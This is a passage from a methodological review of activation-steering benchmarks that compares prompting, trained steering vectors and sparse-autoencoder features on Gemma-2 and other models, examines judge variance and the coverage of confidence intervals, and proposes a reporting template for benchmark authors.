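|---|---|---|
| Base models | Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | Same |
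| Source of concepts | SAE descriptions from Neuronpedia | Same |
| Test prompts | Alpaca-Eval | Same |
| LLM judge | GPT-4o mini, temperature 1 | GPT-4o mini, temperature 0 |
| Judge instructions | Three ratings from 0 to 2 | Same |
| Request for a steering prompt | One template | Same template, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the writer |
| Training replies | GPT-4o mini and the tested model | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
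| Layer | Two per model | Layer 20 for single-layer methods |
| Steering factor | One per method and concept | One per method for most comparisons |
| Outcome | Concept, relevance and fluency | 15 measures |

If Gemma-2 follows instructions unusually well, or GPT-4o mini gives higher scores to the writing style of prompted models, prompting will score higher on both benchmarks. With a method-by-judge variance component of 0.010 and no other error, two studies with different judges would lower the smallest detectable gap from 0.28 to 0.20. If both studies used the same judge, the gap would stay at 0.28. SteerScope does provide new evidence that the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o mini having written the training replies and steering prompts.

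### More of the concept, more side effects

SteerScope's larger contribution is measuring side effects. Yang and colleagues tracked eleven, including losses in relevance, fluency, knowledge and mathematics, as well as changes in social bias, jailbreaks and needless refusals. They expressed each loss as a fraction of its scale and averaged them. A-PSR, the trained vector with a different strength at each token, raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12, respectively.

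A-PSR is an unusual rival to prompting because it learns from it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte found that a steering prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, and they designed A-PSR to imitate this pattern. They report that the approach compares favorably with prompting on AxBench. Their training procedure can also discard prompted replies that failed to express the concept, a selection step that ordinary prompting lacks.

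The English part of SteerScope's language test shows where the two methods differ. All figures are changes from the unsteered model, over 50 concepts with 20 requests each.

| | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Harmonic-mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B: steering prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 2B: fixed sentence | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 2B: A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
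| 9B: steering prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| 9B: fixed sentence | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| 9B: A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |

The fixed sentence, a second prompting method, is an instruction to answer with content related to the concept even if the answer makes no sense. On the 9B model, it increases expression of the concept slightly more than A-PSR does but reduces relevance much more. A blunter prompt can therefore produce stronger expression with more side effects, just as activation steering can.

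Comparing the two prompts also gives a rough idea of how much the wording matters. On the 2B model, their harmonic-mean gains differ by 0.24, more than twice A-PSR's lead of 0.10 over the better prompt. On the 9B model, the prompts differ by 0.04 and A-PSR leads by 0.15. One judge isn't enough to confirm either lead. The order also reversed with the smaller training set of 24 examples.

### What SteerScope's intervals cover

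Yang and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling only the concepts. They say the intervals leave out uncertainty from generation, judging and training seeds. So if an interval excludes zero, the gap would probably hold for a new list of concepts, but it might not hold with a new judge or a newly trained vector.

Another set of intervals in the paper is easy to misread as accounting for noise in the scores. To test whether weighting the eleven side effects equally mattered, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked for each whether any other method had both higher concept expression and a lower average side effect than the steering prompt. With all sets of weights equally likely, no other method did in 99.83% of draws on the 2B model, with an interval from 99.83% to 99.84%. That interval covers only the random drawing of weights, so it would be just as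 narrow if the underlying scores were very noisy.

The check is useful because about 260 other combinations of method and factor could have beaten the steering prompt by luck, and none did when the side effects had nearly equal weights. When the draws put most of the weight on a few side effects, the steering prompt came out best in 88.6% of those draws on the 2B model and 92.1% on the 9B model, so a user who cares about only one or two side effects may find a better combination.

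But prompting isn't necessarily better just because nothing beats it on both counts. The steering prompt has fewer side effects than A-PSR, while A-PSR makes the model express the concept more, so the choice depends on how much a user values each.

### Other judges and other concepts

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) changes several of the facets that AxBench and SteerScope share. It tests Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B as well as Gemma-2-9B, and uses Qwen-2.5-32B as the judge for everything except truthfulness. Its method, CCS, starts from a difference in means and keeps only the part that lies along directions in which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. The results for Gemma are below.

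| | Unsteered | Prompting | Difference in means | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts (0 to 2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Personality (0 to 100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotion (0 to 100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |
| Truthfulness (0 to 100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |

On AxBench's concepts, prompting leads CCS by 0.19 on both Gemma and Llama. This is better support for AxBench's result than SteerScope provides, because the judge and one of the models are new. On the other three kinds of target, even a plain difference in means beats prompting on Gemma. (Xu and colleagues also found that added vectors can match prompting on their broadest concepts.)

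The comparison probably favors the vectors somewhat. The prompt was a short instruction, "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses", whereas Xenos and colleagues tuned the activation-based methods for each concept. For personality and emotion, they reported the strongest expression that kept fluency and relevance above 85, but a single prompt has no strength setting to adjust. Still, there is now clear evidence against the claim that prompting beats activation steering on every kind of concept. One can still defend the narrower claim that prompting beats most activation-based methods at bringing an arbitrary topic into a reply.

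We don't yet know whether prompting also beats A-PSR. The easiest useful step is to have a judge from another company rescore the SteerScope replies. A fuller test would use three steering prompts per concept and three trained copies of A-PSR, on 50 concepts with five requests each. That is 1,500 replies per base model, or 9,000 ratings with two judges. At least one base model should come from outside the Gemma family.

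### Do sparse autoencoders steer poorly?

AxBench's 0.165 for SAEs may be no better than the score of an unsteered model. Wu and colleagues don't report an unsteered score, but Xenos and colleagues measured 0.17 for unsteered Gemma-2-9B on AxBench concepts. AxBench's SAE scores on that model were 0.191 and 0.140. The judges differ, so the comparison is approximate. In SteerScope, SAE features raised the English score by 0.07 on the 2B model and 0.08 on the 9B model, while a random direction changed it by −0.01 and 0.03.

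The object of measurement in these tests is an SAE together with a rule for choosing the feature, which was to rely on Neuronpedia's description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions often describe individual words rather than broader ideas, which accounts for part of the poor result. SteerScope's concepts come from the same source, so a poor score there could also reflect either a bad feature or a bad description.

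Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used a different rule and dropped features with a low *output score*. To compute the score, they amplified each feature while the model read "In my experience," and measured how much this raised the probability of the words the feature should promote. The table shows the effect of dropping them on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B.

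| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench, as published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At layer 31, three quarters of the improvement appeared before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have drawn different requests or that the judge may be unstable. Random variation can't explain a difference this large. Scores between 0 and 2 that average 0.140 and 0.387 have standard deviations of at most 0.51 and 0.79, so the standard error of the difference over 500 concepts is at most 0.042, while the observed difference is 0.247. Something systematic must have changed, perhaps the judge or the intervention. Arad and colleagues describe amplifying a feature and then rebuilding the activation from the SAE, whereas Wu and colleagues add the feature's direction to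 the original activation.

Filtering also changes which concepts are averaged. In a separate sample of features, an output score threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60%. The filtered average therefore covers concepts that SAEs handle well, but Arad and colleagues compare it with averages for LoRA and ReFT-r1 over all 500 concepts.

### What the 2026 rebuttal changed

In *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that are active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest. After removing rare tags and features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum. On several forums, the SAE scores came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but prompting still scored higher.

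They changed many things at once, but a control run, their ablations and AxBench's own tests help to separate the causes.

| Change from AxBench | Does it explain the higher scores? |
|---|---|
| Holding the feature at a set value | Unlikely; on the 9B model in AxBench, this lowered the scores to 0.126 and 0.120 |
| Sparser SAEs | Hardly; sparsity made little difference |
| Filter by output score | A little; the gain was modest |
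| New measurements, with 20 requests and cross-validation | Unlikely; 100 random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions still scored about as poorly as in AxBench |
| Choice of features | Yes, in part; the chosen features beat random ones even with their old descriptions |
| Tags as concepts | Yes, in part; prompting's scores rose too |

The reversal therefore comes mostly from choosing better features and simpler concepts, and much less from the steering operation or the measurement. The design can't fully separate the effects of features and concepts, because each new feature brings its own concept. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the judge's better understanding of simple tags isn't the whole explanation, since SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating. Easier concepts could still have narrowed that gap, either because prompting was close to the top of the scale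 on many of them or because SAEs represent common topics better.

The title claims more than the experiment can show. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA or DiffMean on the tags. Since prompting scored higher on the new list, the other baselines might have too. The claim also applies only to Gemma so far, because the same procedure didn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

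AxBench's result holds for features chosen by their Neuronpedia descriptions, but it doesn't support the broader claim that SAE features can't steer. There is also no agreed way to choose features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose features by the change in token confidence, which raised scores from AxBench's judge on three base models, with the largest relative gain on Gemma-2-2B. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores isn't the best rule, and that similar features that this rule misses can work about as well.

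Users need to know how often an SAE has a good feature for a concept they already have in mind. To find out, someone could fix a list of 100 concepts before looking at any SAE, half of them Stack Exchange tags and half behaviors that users want. They would then test SAEs, LoRA, DiffMean and prompting on that list, giving each method the same training examples and search budget. If an SAE had no suitable feature for a concept, they would still include the concept in the SAE's average, using the unsteered model's score.

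### A reporting template

Benchmark authors can make this kind of audit much easier by reporting the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The methods, base models, concepts and requests it covers; whether it is relative or absolute |
| Conditions | The number of concepts, test prompts, judges, judge instructions, steering prompts and trained copies; which facets are random |
| Coverage | Any concepts that a method skipped, and how they count in its average |
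| Tuning | The number of replies each method used to choose its settings |
| Scores | Every rating and the composite, with the unsteered model and a random direction for comparison |
| Variance | The components, with intervals |
| Precision | The minimum detectable difference, and the facets that each interval covers |
| Gaps | The facets with only one condition |
| Data | Every rating, labeled by method, copy, concept, test prompt and judge |

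Even without a full G-study, a paper can prevent most misreadings with two sentences. For SteerScope's English test, they might read: "On Gemma-2-9B, A-PSR's gain was 0.15 points higher than the steering prompt's, across 50 concepts with 20 requests each. We used one judge, one steering prompt per concept and one trained copy, so we can't say how much of the difference is due to those choices."
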